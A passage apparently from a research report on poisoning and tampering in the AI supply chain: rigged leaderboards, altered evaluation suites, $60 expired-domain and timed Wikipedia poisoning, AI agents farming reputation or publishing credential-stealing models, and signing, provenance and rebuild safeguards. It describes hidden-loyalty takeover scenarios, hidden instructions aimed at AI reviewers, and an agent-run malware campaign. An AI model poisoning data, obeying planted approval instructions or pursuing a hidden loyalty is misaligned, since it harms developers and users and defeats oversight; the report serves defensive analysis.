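$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}$$

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation using more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models. Each kind could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and a combination could raise one by up to 45. Dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total could raise a model by two or three places. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could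 improve a model's rank.

These were simulations, and a live site can limit how often people vote and look for suspicious accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that changing the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes, and it led Arena to strengthen its defences. At the time, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

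On a leaderboard that ranks models by votes, a dishonest operator could change the ranking more easily than a dishonest voter could. The Decoder reports research in which removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first. Operators have good reasons to delete suspicious votes, so a few more deletions might go unnoticed.

Operators also set the rules for developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company had tested 27 private versions of a model on Arena before publishing one, which entered the ranking in second place. Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of this problem is debated. Either way, letting developers reveal only their best result can change a ranking without anyone tampering with votes.

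### When the test is the check on a poisoned model

An attacker with a well-hidden backdoor may not need to alter the tests, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. Control of a test is more useful when the poison has a visible effect. If poisoned data made a model more willing to help with dangerous requests, a sound safety test might reveal this and lead the developer to examine the data. An altered test would remove that warning, and it could also discredit a correct result from another test. If a private test suggested that a model was dangerous, and the testers checked the result against a public suite that had been tampered with, they might conclude that the private test was faulty.

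Tests also help developers such as Ai2 decide what to train on. Someone who controlled one of those tests could make a poisoned dataset appear to improve the model, and might get it accepted that way even without write access to the training data.

One organisation may look after both data and tests. For example, EleutherAI worked on the Common Pile and maintains the harness, though someone with authority over one doesn't necessarily have authority over the other.

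### Would anyone notice?

No maintainer is publicly known to have deliberately corrupted an evaluation suite. This is only mildly reassuring, because a deliberate change could look just like the honest mistakes described above.

People would probably notice tampering with a test sooner than tampering with a large dataset. A reviewer can read every changed answer in a set of 2,500 questions, but can't read the billions of documents in Dolma 3. Many people also run the same tests on the same public models, so a sudden change in a familiar score stands out.

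Developers and their supporters also have a strong motive to investigate low scores. In the MMLU case, users on a Hugging Face forum discussed a problem with how the harness split text into tokens that had put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. Meta later helped the leaderboard's staff find an error in how they read answers to a mathematics test. The staff explained this after a user, MaziyarPanahi, asked in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* why a model's headline score was higher than its detailed results implied. The staff still had the models' original answers, so they only had to score them again, whereas repairing a poisoned model could mean retraining it.

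Small changes would be much harder to spot. If a maintainer altered 25 answers in a test of 2,500 questions, no model's score could move by more than one percentage point. Someone who checked the test by running a model on 250 random questions would have a margin of error of about six points if the model got half of them right. Abbas and colleagues also found that scores often differ from published ones because researchers leave out details such as the model's exact settings. A one-point change could reverse the order of two closely matched models, but it couldn't make a dangerous model look safe unless only a few questions tested for that danger.

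Running a test again doesn't expose a fault in the code if everyone uses the same code. Hugging Face's staff could investigate the MMLU scores because they had three separate programs to compare. Very difficult questions are also hard to check, and Zhai and colleagues left 689 of them unsettled.

Competition between developers protects less against scores that are too high. A company will complain if a test makes its model look dangerous, but it has little reason to question one that makes the model look safe. If a maintainer weakened a safety test equally for every model, the ranking might not change, and no developer would be at a disadvantage.

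## Why would an attacker spend years on this when cheaper routes exist?

Infiltrating a project is slow and can fail at any point. The maintainers may never give the newcomer any authority, or developers may stop using the project. An outsider can sometimes get bad data into the same models within days.

### Poisoning a dataset for $60

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would be too bulky or legally risky to distribute. Each user downloads the images from the original websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reported that some of these websites' domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M,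 two large datasets of captioned images.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests to see whether anyone would have received poisoned data. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent back only an error message. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, whose domains would have cost up to $1,000 in total. A model trained on that copy mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of their tests. Attacks meant to get a picture classified as unsafe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

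Their second attack was on Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and any bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there permanently. The snapshot program processed articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. From past editing records, they estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and their estimate ignores the limits and bans that would stop anyone from editing on that scale.

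Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the expired domains. Six datasets now include a checksum for each image, and the researchers added an option to the most popular download tool to discard images that don't match. This stops the attack but also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no checksums. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be added. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either remedy.

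All these defences depend on honest maintainers. A checksum shows that an image hasn't changed since the maintainer listed it, so a dishonest maintainer could list a poisoned image with a valid checksum. Closing outsiders' routes therefore makes a maintainer's authority more valuable to an attacker.

### The other cheap routes

An attacker can also upload a bad model under a new name. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a November 2026 scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Most of those downloads were of two models that became dangerous only with an update the day before the count. The hub's most popular model had about 100,000 times the five models' total in a July snapshot.

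Outsiders can plant text as well. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public GitHub repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. The text reportedly let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray" because an outsider can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

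Finally, attackers can steal a real maintainer's access, sometimes without deceiving anyone, since people leave working tokens in public files.

| Route | Time or money | How long the attacker keeps control | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | $60 a year for 0.01% of a dataset | While the attacker pays for the domain | Whether users verify checksums |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | A little editing | Minutes or hours, but the snapshot is permanent | Whether an editor removes the text first |
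| Upload under a new name | Hours | Until the hub removes it | Whether anybody uses it |
| Account takeover | About two weeks for Axios | About three hours for Axios | Whether the real maintainer notices |
| Long infiltration | More than two years for XZ Utils | Until someone finds out | Whether the project ever grants authority |

The money matters less than the table might suggest. Paying someone $50 an hour to contribute ten hours a week for two years would cost about $52,000. That is more than 800 times the price of the domains, but a government could easily afford it. The two-year wait is harder to justify because the result isn't guaranteed.

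### What the extra time buys

A quick takeover works well against software because so many computers download the new version at once. By contrast, Conceptual Captions 3M, the most downloaded of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues monitored, had 29 or more downloads a month. At 29 a month, a bad version that stayed up for three hours would have had roughly an 11% chance of reaching even one user. Their counting method was strict, and popular text datasets on Hugging Face are downloaded far more often. But an attacker who wants to affect one particular company may have to wait a long time for it to download a new copy. An attacker who has become a maintainer can poison every release until the company downloads one.

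A maintainer also knows how the project filters its data. Banerjee and Aarne expect insiders at AI companies to succeed more often than outsiders for this reason. The advantage is smaller for a maintainer of an open dataset, because a company that downloads the dataset may apply its own private filters.

A maintainer's authority over people may be worth more to an attacker than access to the files. A maintainer can approve an accomplice's changes and help choose the next maintainer. The group that ran Croatian Wikipedia did something similar when it installed allies as checkusers, who can look up the IP addresses behind accounts.

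An infiltrator can also explain away a bad edit more easily than someone using a stolen token. If the token was stolen, the real maintainer will deny making the edit, and everyone will know there has been a break-in. An infiltrator can apologise for a faulty filter and fix it. Jia Tan gained a little time in a similar way in March 2024 by giving a false explanation for the memory errors.

Still, a thief with a stolen token could act differently from the Axios attacker, changing a few hundred rows in a dataset and never returning. If the maintainers rarely look at their data, those rows might remain for years, and the thief would get most of the benefits of infiltration with very little work. Long infiltration is only worth the effort where somebody would notice an unexplained edit but would accept one from a colleague.

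### Thieves and states

For a thief, a fast attack is usually better than a slow one. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 29 July 2026, links the Axios attack to the theft of Josh Junon's npm account the previous September. AWS has medium confidence that one financially motivated North Korean group carried out both. It cites an estimate that Junon's packages, chalk and debug, had affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Palmer's *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* (2026) reports that Microsoft blames the same group for the Mastra attack.

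Poisoning a model is a poor way to steal money. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of likely attackers because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. They also consider an attacker who poisons a model to overrate certain shares and buys them before the model's advice raises their price, but they think this would be hard to time and might attract regulators.

The most likely attackers are probably states. A state can wait, and may want an effect that brings in no money, such as a coding assistant that writes insecure software for a rival's government. The risk of being identified holds states back, because it could bring sanctions or retaliation. A volunteer project reduces that risk because its contributors can stay anonymous, as Jia Tan has.

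There is good evidence that at least one state invests in getting people into organisations under false identities. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there, about twice as many as a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). However, the same people might have no interest in maintaining a dataset, because a job pays a salary from the first month and volunteering doesn't.

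AWS also describes attackers who publish a useful package and maintain it properly "for weeks or months" before abusing it, or who try to become contributors to an existing project. This is limited evidence for infiltration, because the only cases AWS names are XZ Utils and the chalk, debug and Axios attacks. In the last three, the attackers deceived a maintainer and did no honest work on the project.

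### Hidden loyalties

The most serious reason a patient attacker might have is to give a model a hidden loyalty, meaning a lasting aim of serving someone other than its developers and users. Unlike a model with an ordinary backdoor, one with a hidden loyalty would work out for itself how to pursue that aim and would try to avoid detection.

Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) describes how such an attack could become a catastrophe. In one scenario, an AI company uses its models to do nearly all of its research, including training their successors. A model with a hidden loyalty interferes with that training so that the next models share the loyalty. Eventually all the company's most powerful systems have it, and they help its beneficiary seize power. In another scenario, the loyalty stays dormant until someone inside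 the company introduces a password, which the models then pass to one another.

Forethought thinks these attacks could be catastrophic only once AI is as good as human experts at AI research. In January, it also thought testers could probably catch a hidden loyalty in the models of the time just by examining their behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether anyone could create such a loyalty by poisoning pretraining data, because it may require more precise changes than an attacker could make that way. No experiment described so far has come close to creating one. Even the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned learned only to run one fixed command.

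An open dataset would be a roundabout way for a state to plant a hidden loyalty in a leading commercial model. Precise changes are easier in the later stages of training, but companies mostly use private data for those stages, and only insiders can reach it. Forethought suspects that the leading companies can't reliably stop someone from swapping a deployed model for a doctored one, which would make poisoning unnecessary. A spy who could get a job at the company would have little reason to spend two years on a public dataset. Poisoning a public dataset makes more sense against organisations the spy can't join, or against the many small developers who fine-tune on public data.

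### Has AI lowered the price?

Infiltrating a project takes a lot of skilled work, which AI agents can now do. On 1 February 2026 someone created a GitHub account under the name Kai Gritun. Within days the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and maintainers of 22 projects had accepted its code, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). The account's GitHub profile didn't show that an AI agent ran it. Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket, found out only because the agent emailed him to offer help.

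Socket called the activity reputation farming, a practice older than AI agents. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) describes people making themselves look busy by commenting on discussions that had already ended. Kai Gritun's contributions were real improvements, and the account advertised paid help with AI agents, so its purpose was probably commercial. CSO Online did not report that any project had given the account write access. The case shows that an agent can quickly do what Jia Tan did in the first few months, but it does not show that an agent can win the trust Jia Tan gained later.

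Maintainers may not know which of their contributors are AI agents. On the forum LessWrong, DeDeo described a newcomer whose contributions had puzzled a project's maintainer. The newcomer claimed, implausibly, to work at Microsoft and had no consistent interests. It was unclear whether this was a person using AI to build a reputation or an AI acting alone. Someone replied, surely exaggerating, that all open-source repositories are like this now.

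AI agents have made the quick routes easier too. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent that the security company JFrog caught on 24 November 2026 publishing models on Hugging Face that stole passwords and access keys. The agent used a new account with no reputation. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the malware ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's credentials. Five hours later the agent released another malicious model, which Hugging Face did not flag. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and JFrog knew of no victims. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

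Another account, hackerbot-claw, was more successful. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls it autonomous or semi-autonomous and reports that in February it attacked the automated build systems of six large open-source projects over about 37 hours. It ran its own code in three of them.

AI doesn't obviously make infiltration the better option, but it does remove one disadvantage, which is that a human infiltrator can spend two years on a project and get nothing. Someone with a good agent could run fifty false contributors in parallel and wait to see which ones gain authority. The accounts would still need to age, and a maintainer might still want a video call, but the attacker's own time would hardly be a constraint. But if any agent can produce a year of decent patches, maintainers may stop treating that record as a reason to trust someone.

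Reviewers have new tools as well. In the first week of a programme that pairs security engineers and OpenAI's models with open-source maintainers, the participants found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 pull requests across 19 projects (Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026)). AI also helped Hugging Face detect and reconstruct the July break-in, though commercial models refused to analyse the malware and the company had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). (This Axios is a news site, not the JavaScript library.)

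These tools also create work for maintainers. Trail of Bits admits that maintainers have to separate real faults from a "firehose" of plausible false ones. In March, volunteers complained about receiving too many vague, mistaken reports from AI agents (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). A tired maintainer with a full inbox is more likely to accept help from a stranger, as Lasse Collin did.

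AI reviewers are also much better at finding a flaw in a program than poison in a dataset. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge couldn't pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to achieve. AWS expects attackers to hide instructions in their files telling AI reviewers to approve the files. So for open datasets, AI has probably helped infiltrators more so far than the people checking their work.

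### What the few known cases prove

XZ Utils is the only proven long infiltration of a widely used project, and there is no public case involving an AI dataset. Sceptics can reasonably take this as a sign that attackers prefer the cheaper routes. How strong a sign depends on how likely an infiltrator is to be exposed. Suppose there have been n infiltrations of AI datasets, each with an independent probability d of having become public by now. The chance that the public would know of none is

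$$P(\text{no known case}) = (1-d)^n$$

If each infiltration had a 20% chance of becoming known, five would all stay hidden about a third of the time, but twenty would do so only about 1% of the time. If the chance were 5%, even twenty would all stay hidden more than a third of the time. The lack of known cases therefore makes a large number of infiltrations unlikely unless they are very hard to detect, but it can't rule out a handful.

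Nobody knows d, but there are reasons to think it is low. Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor partly by luck, after noticing slow logins, and poisoned text wouldn't cause that symptom. While investigating the Axios attackers in 2026, AWS discovered that they had put a malicious file into a little-used npm package, typo-crypto, in March 2025. The file ran only when it received a particular input, and it had apparently gone unreported for a year, even though it was ordinary malware on an index that security companies watch constantly.

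Nobody seems to have used the cheap attack either, which weakens the sceptics' argument. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions 3M and a sample of LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only suspicious domain belonged to someone showing advertisements. If hardly anyone was poisoning datasets for $60, the effort infiltration takes can't be the main reason that nobody is known to have tried it. More likely, few attackers have yet wanted to poison a model, or they doubted that it would work. Either could change as people give models more important work.

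Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Forethought proposes contests in which one team poisons a model's training data and another tries to detect it. The attackers would gradually get more advantages, including the chance to practise against the defenders' methods. If practice made little difference, knowing the filters would be of little use to an infiltrator. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise similar exercises in which security companies try to poison the leading models.

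Researchers could compare the routes better by testing them on a real dataset. With the project's permission, they could add harmless marked documents, some from outside, some with a borrowed access token and some through a trusted maintainer, and record which ones survived into a trained model. If the documents added with the token survived as often as the maintainer's, and nobody noticed for six months, long infiltration would look like a waste of effort. Comparing old copies of popular datasets with current ones might reveal a real attack of either kind. For AI agents, the sign to watch for is a project giving one write access because it believes the agent is a person.

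## Which technical safeguards still work when the maintainer is the attacker?

Most technical safeguards for open projects either keep strangers out or record who published a file. Neither helps much when the project has made the attacker a maintainer. Checks on a file's contents can still help, though they work better for software than for training data.

### Safer logins and publishing

Two-factor login stops a thief who has only the maintainer's password. It didn't protect Josh Junon, who typed his login code into a fake page, or Jason Saayman, whose computer the attacker controlled. A hardware security key would probably have protected Junon, because it works only on the genuine site. It would have done little for Saayman, since the attacker could use accounts that were already logged in.

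Trusted publishing replaces stored access tokens with short-lived ones, much as Hugging Face's newer publishing option does. A maintainer registers an automated build process with the package index, which gives the process a new token for each release. The process can also produce a signed provenance record that names the repository, the build instructions and the exact version of the code. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled npm packages with regular releases and found such records for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones.

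Under Trusted Publishing, as on Hugging Face, someone who can change the build instructions may still be able to publish. The system can also have flaws, such as the one Adebayo (2026) reported in October in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*.

npm has since added a further step called staged publishing, which GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) had announced as a way for maintainers to catch unintended changes. A new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, according to The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks*. This should stop an attacker who controls only the build process. A dishonest maintainer would simply approve the release.

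### Malicious releases with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools for building websites. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack had done most of what security experts recommend. Every maintainer used two-factor login, and the project had adopted trusted publishing so there would be no long-lived token to steal, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

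The attackers published malicious TanStack packages without needing to deceive a maintainer. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software, explains that one of TanStack's automated checks ran an outsider's code with TanStack's own permissions. That code left altered files in a store that the release process also used. When the release process next ran, the attackers' code took the process's short-lived token and published the packages. The provenance records were accurate because the packages had come from the right repository and build process. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral.

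More cases followed within months. On 1 June, attackers hijacked a build process to compromise 32 Red Hat packages, again with valid provenance (Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026)). In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* adds that the malware republished itself on three package indexes.

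A case from 9 September is closer to the abuse of a maintainer's authority. Someone used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes to attack dforge-mcp, a package that connects language models to other software. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker edited the build instructions so that any change to the main copy of the code would trigger a release. npm trusted the repository's build process, so write access was enough to publish. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, suspects that malware on a developer's computer gave the attacker access but couldn't confirm it.

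These cases are still a small minority. Santos-Grueiro examined public warnings about malicious npm packages from April 2023 to September 2026 and found that 119 of the 4,229 malicious versions, spread across 46 packages, had come through the project's own trusted publisher. The share may grow as more projects adopt trusted publishing, because attackers will then have fewer long-lived tokens to steal.

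Matteo Collina, the Fastify maintainer whom the Axios attackers also approached, argues in *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) that trusted publishing can confirm who published a package, but not whether that person meant to publish it. No publishing system can distinguish a maintainer from an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer. Collina thinks provenance can even make matters worse by making a malicious release look credible.

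Axios already used trusted publishing for its main release line, and the malicious versions lacked the record that usually comes with a release. This makes it a weaker example than Collina suggests, since he argues that the malicious release would have carried a valid record if the project had used trusted publishing. Santos-Grueiro calculates that an optional setting in pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, would have refused both malicious versions because the record was missing. But the attacker also controlled the npm account and could have registered a different trusted publisher, so Collina's broader argument still holds.

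The argument applies even more strongly to long infiltration. Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer of XZ Utils and published the backdoor deliberately. A valid signature on the compromised release could have confirmed only that it came from Jia Tan.

### What provenance is still good for

Provenance makes an attack easier to investigate. In the dforge-mcp case, the provenance record is still in a public log and identifies the attacker's code change, so investigators knew where to look. In the TanStack case, the records pointed to two runs of the release process, both of which had failed. SLSA says that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

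Provenance also stops some attacks. An impostor who uploads a package from another repository can't produce a record that names the genuine repository. According to SLSA, a build system with stricter isolation, which npm's provenance doesn't require, would have prevented the TanStack attackers from passing altered files between processes. Such a system would protect better against outsiders, but it would still build whatever code a dishonest maintainer supplied.

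Users can also check whether a package has suddenly stopped publishing provenance records, as the pnpm setting does. Santos-Grueiro tested the setting on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and it flagged 17. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never published such records. Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the check by adding a record of their own. The setting also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, mostly because of one legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

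A change in the identity that signs a package's releases could be a useful warning that ownership has been transferred. Comparing the full identity produced alerts for 75.8% of the packages with at least two suitable signatures, largely because the identity includes the name of the code branch or release. Ignoring that name reduced the figure to 13.9%. A developer could investigate that many alerts, though most would probably have an innocent cause.

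For datasets, good records would mostly help after an attack. If maintainers discovered that a colleague was dishonest, they could list every file that person had changed and every model trained on those files. Most of the necessary information doesn't exist today. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated lists of components from the hub's model pages and found that their completeness averaged 54 out of 100, with documentation the weakest part.

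### Fixed versions and signed models

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that nobody can practically forge. A developer who records a dataset's hash and checks it at every download will notice if anyone, including the hub's own staff, has changed the data. Specifying a fixed version has a similar effect. After the malicious version of Axios reached the system OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications, OpenAI had to replace the certificates for several products. According to Collina, the company found that its build instructions had used a movable label instead of a fixed version.

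Neither method protects against poison that was already there. Developers also have to update eventually, and must then decide again whether to trust the project.

Signing adds the publisher's identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) says its model-signing project provides tools for models of any size and format. The software hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A user's computer later recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, which reveals changes made after signing and files from an impostor without the right key. OpenSSF also warns that nothing on the public hubs indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training.

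NVIDIA now signs every model it hosts in its catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing would be convenient for volunteers, but if the hub signs whatever an account uploads, someone who has stolen the account will get a valid signature too.

Nobody appears to have published the share of models on Hugging Face that carry a signature. Even when a model is signed, users generally have to verify the signature themselves, because enforcement at download "remains manual" (*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026)). For a rough comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to ordinary code, and the developers who sign tend to be more security-conscious than most.

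Signing only part of a model isn't enough. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings that accompany a model's weights. Publishers often leave these templates and settings unsigned. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent this attack, but this is rare on open hubs.

Datasets are further behind. *Sentry* (2025) proposes a system for signing and checking datasets as well as models, but no published figures show how many datasets are signed. Six of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now have checksums, but the maintainers supply those checksums themselves.

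### Rebuilding the file

An independent person can sometimes repeat the work that produced a file and compare the results, which is one of the few checks that doesn't depend on trusting the maintainer. Lasse Collin did this with one of Jia Tan's earlier archives, though not with the infected one. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian can now be rebuilt exactly.

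Liu and Tsai tried to do the same for language models. Many people run a quantized model, a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer bits and fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the original developer often makes this copy, and that person could add a backdoor and sign the result with a valid signature. The original developer's signature wouldn't reveal the change because it covers only the full-sized weights.

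Researchers examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to rebuild them without guesswork, but for 148 of them the original weights and other main inputs were available. The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, supplying two missing details: a compiler setting and the precise recipe for compressing each part of the model. Seven of the eight rebuilt files matched the originals exactly. Publishers could therefore make many of these models checkable by recording a few more details.

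A successful rebuild shows that the copy matches the original. If the original weights contain a backdoor, a rebuild by an honest party will usually reproduce it, and the hashes will match.

Rebuilding a dataset from its published code and sources could also expose documents that an insider added after filtering, even if nobody recognised them as poison. It could not expose poison already in the sources, or a bad choice of sources that the published code follows correctly.

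A checker wouldn't have to rebuild the whole dataset. Suppose that m of its N documents don't match their supposed sources, and the checker rebuilds k documents chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one mismatch is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

If 250 of the 3.87 billion documents in Dolma 3's main mix were false, the checker would need to rebuild about 46 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one. A computer could extract the text of that many archived web pages and compare it with the dataset's version automatically, though no person could read them all.

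This would work only for text that the checker can reproduce reliably, which probably excludes the PDFs that Ai2 converted with an AI tool. Liu and Tsai had a similar problem recomputing the statistics that guide a model's compression. They used the same model and text, but none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, yet using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. If a dataset project published the AI tool's output with a hash, others could check every later step, but they would still have to trust the project about the output itself.

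### Waiting before updating

GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that an automated tool updated a public project to the malicious Axios release within five minutes of its publication. At least 895 public repositories received the same update during the attack. Developers can avoid this by installing only versions that are at least, say, a week old, which gives others time to find problems.

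Delaying the installation of new releases works very well against ordinary malware. The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstructed attacks stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff had earlier found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. Delays are becoming easier to use. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes that GitHub's update tool has offered one since July 2025, and recent versions of pnpm apply a looser one-day delay by default.

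A delay can also hold back an urgent security fix, so developers need a way to make exceptions. A delay helps only if somebody finds the problem before it ends. Debian adopted XZ Utils 5.6.1 eighteen days after Jia Tan released it, so a one-week delay would have made no difference. Poisoned text might go unnoticed for years. For datasets, a delay mainly protects against a takeover that the real maintainer soon discovers.

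### Scanning for malware and poison

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for known malware and checks pickle files for suspicious instructions. It also uses scanners from two outside companies. Kaggle doesn't publicly document any malware scanning of user-uploaded models. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared these services in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* and tested model-loading software that its makers advertise as secure. They found six previously unknown flaws that would let a model run an attacker's code. In their survey, security labels made people more confident in such software than the flaws justified.

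Scanners catch known attack techniques with little effort and on a very large scale. Datadog, which makes one of these tools, acknowledges that its scanner can detect a malicious package only if someone has written a rule for the signs the attacker leaves. Malware scanners also do little against poisoning, which needs no malicious code.

Detecting poison directly is harder. When Esfandiari and colleagues tried their statistical test on traffic-sign photographs, its rate of missed poison was 1.2% higher than the best earlier method's, but its false-alarm rate was 0.4% lower. On CIFAR, a standard set of small images, both rates were lower, by 0.5% and 0.2%. These results are for labelled images with hidden triggers, and they don't show that the test would work on billions of web pages.

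After an ownership transfer or an account takeover, the previous maintainer's releases can usually serve as the clean version the test needs. After a long infiltration, no clean version may exist. Legitimate updates also change a dataset, so a difference between versions alone would not prove poisoning.

Liu and Tsai measured how well a statistical check could detect tampering with a quantized model. The check had to tolerate the small differences that arise when honest people make the same quantized copy on different computers. As a result, an attacker who spread small changes evenly could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights unnoticed, or around three million in the model they used. A change aimed at one particular part of the model also escaped detection. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding wherever possible.

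Other methods look for a backdoor in a finished model without needing the training data. The US intelligence programme that Reese and colleagues describe had the most success with trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. This search takes a lot of computing power, and large language models accept so many inputs that it becomes impractical. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

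Even a test that finds a weakness may not show whether a maintainer planted it, because models sometimes develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors by accident, for example by learning to recognise cows from the grass behind them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model, so the safest response is usually to retrain the model on data from before the suspect gained access.

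### Safeguards against each route

The table shows where each safeguard helps if people use it properly. A maintainer who transfers a project may also hand over the signing key, and then signatures won't reveal the change of ownership.

| Safeguard | Long infiltration | Ownership transfer | Account takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | No | No | Partly: stops a thief who has only the password |
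| Short-lived tokens and trusted publishing | No | No | Partly: leaves no lasting token to steal |
| Hashes and fixed versions | Until the user updates | Until the user updates | Until the user updates |
| Signed models | No | Partly: exposes a new owner without the old key | Partly: fails if the attacker can use the key |
| Provenance records | Afterwards, to trace the damage | Partly: may reveal a new signer or repository | Partly: may reveal an unusual release |
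| Independent rebuilding | Partly: finds files that don't match their sources | Partly: finds files that don't match their sources | Partly: finds files that don't match their sources |
| Delay before updating | Rarely | Rarely | Yes for most malware, rarely for poison |
| Malware scanning | Only for recognisable malicious code | Only for recognisable malicious code | Only for recognisable malicious code |
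| Detection of poison or backdoors | Weak, and there may be no clean version | Weak, but older versions may be clean | Weak, but older versions may be clean |

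## Which governance practices resist a false or captured maintainer?

Technical safeguards do little against someone like Jia Tan, whose authority over XZ Utils came from its real maintainer, Lasse Collin. A project can also make rules about people, such as who must approve whose work and how someone gains or loses authority. Hardly anyone has tested such rules against a real attacker. Most of the evidence comes from attacks on projects that lacked one of these rules, and from one experiment on Linux.

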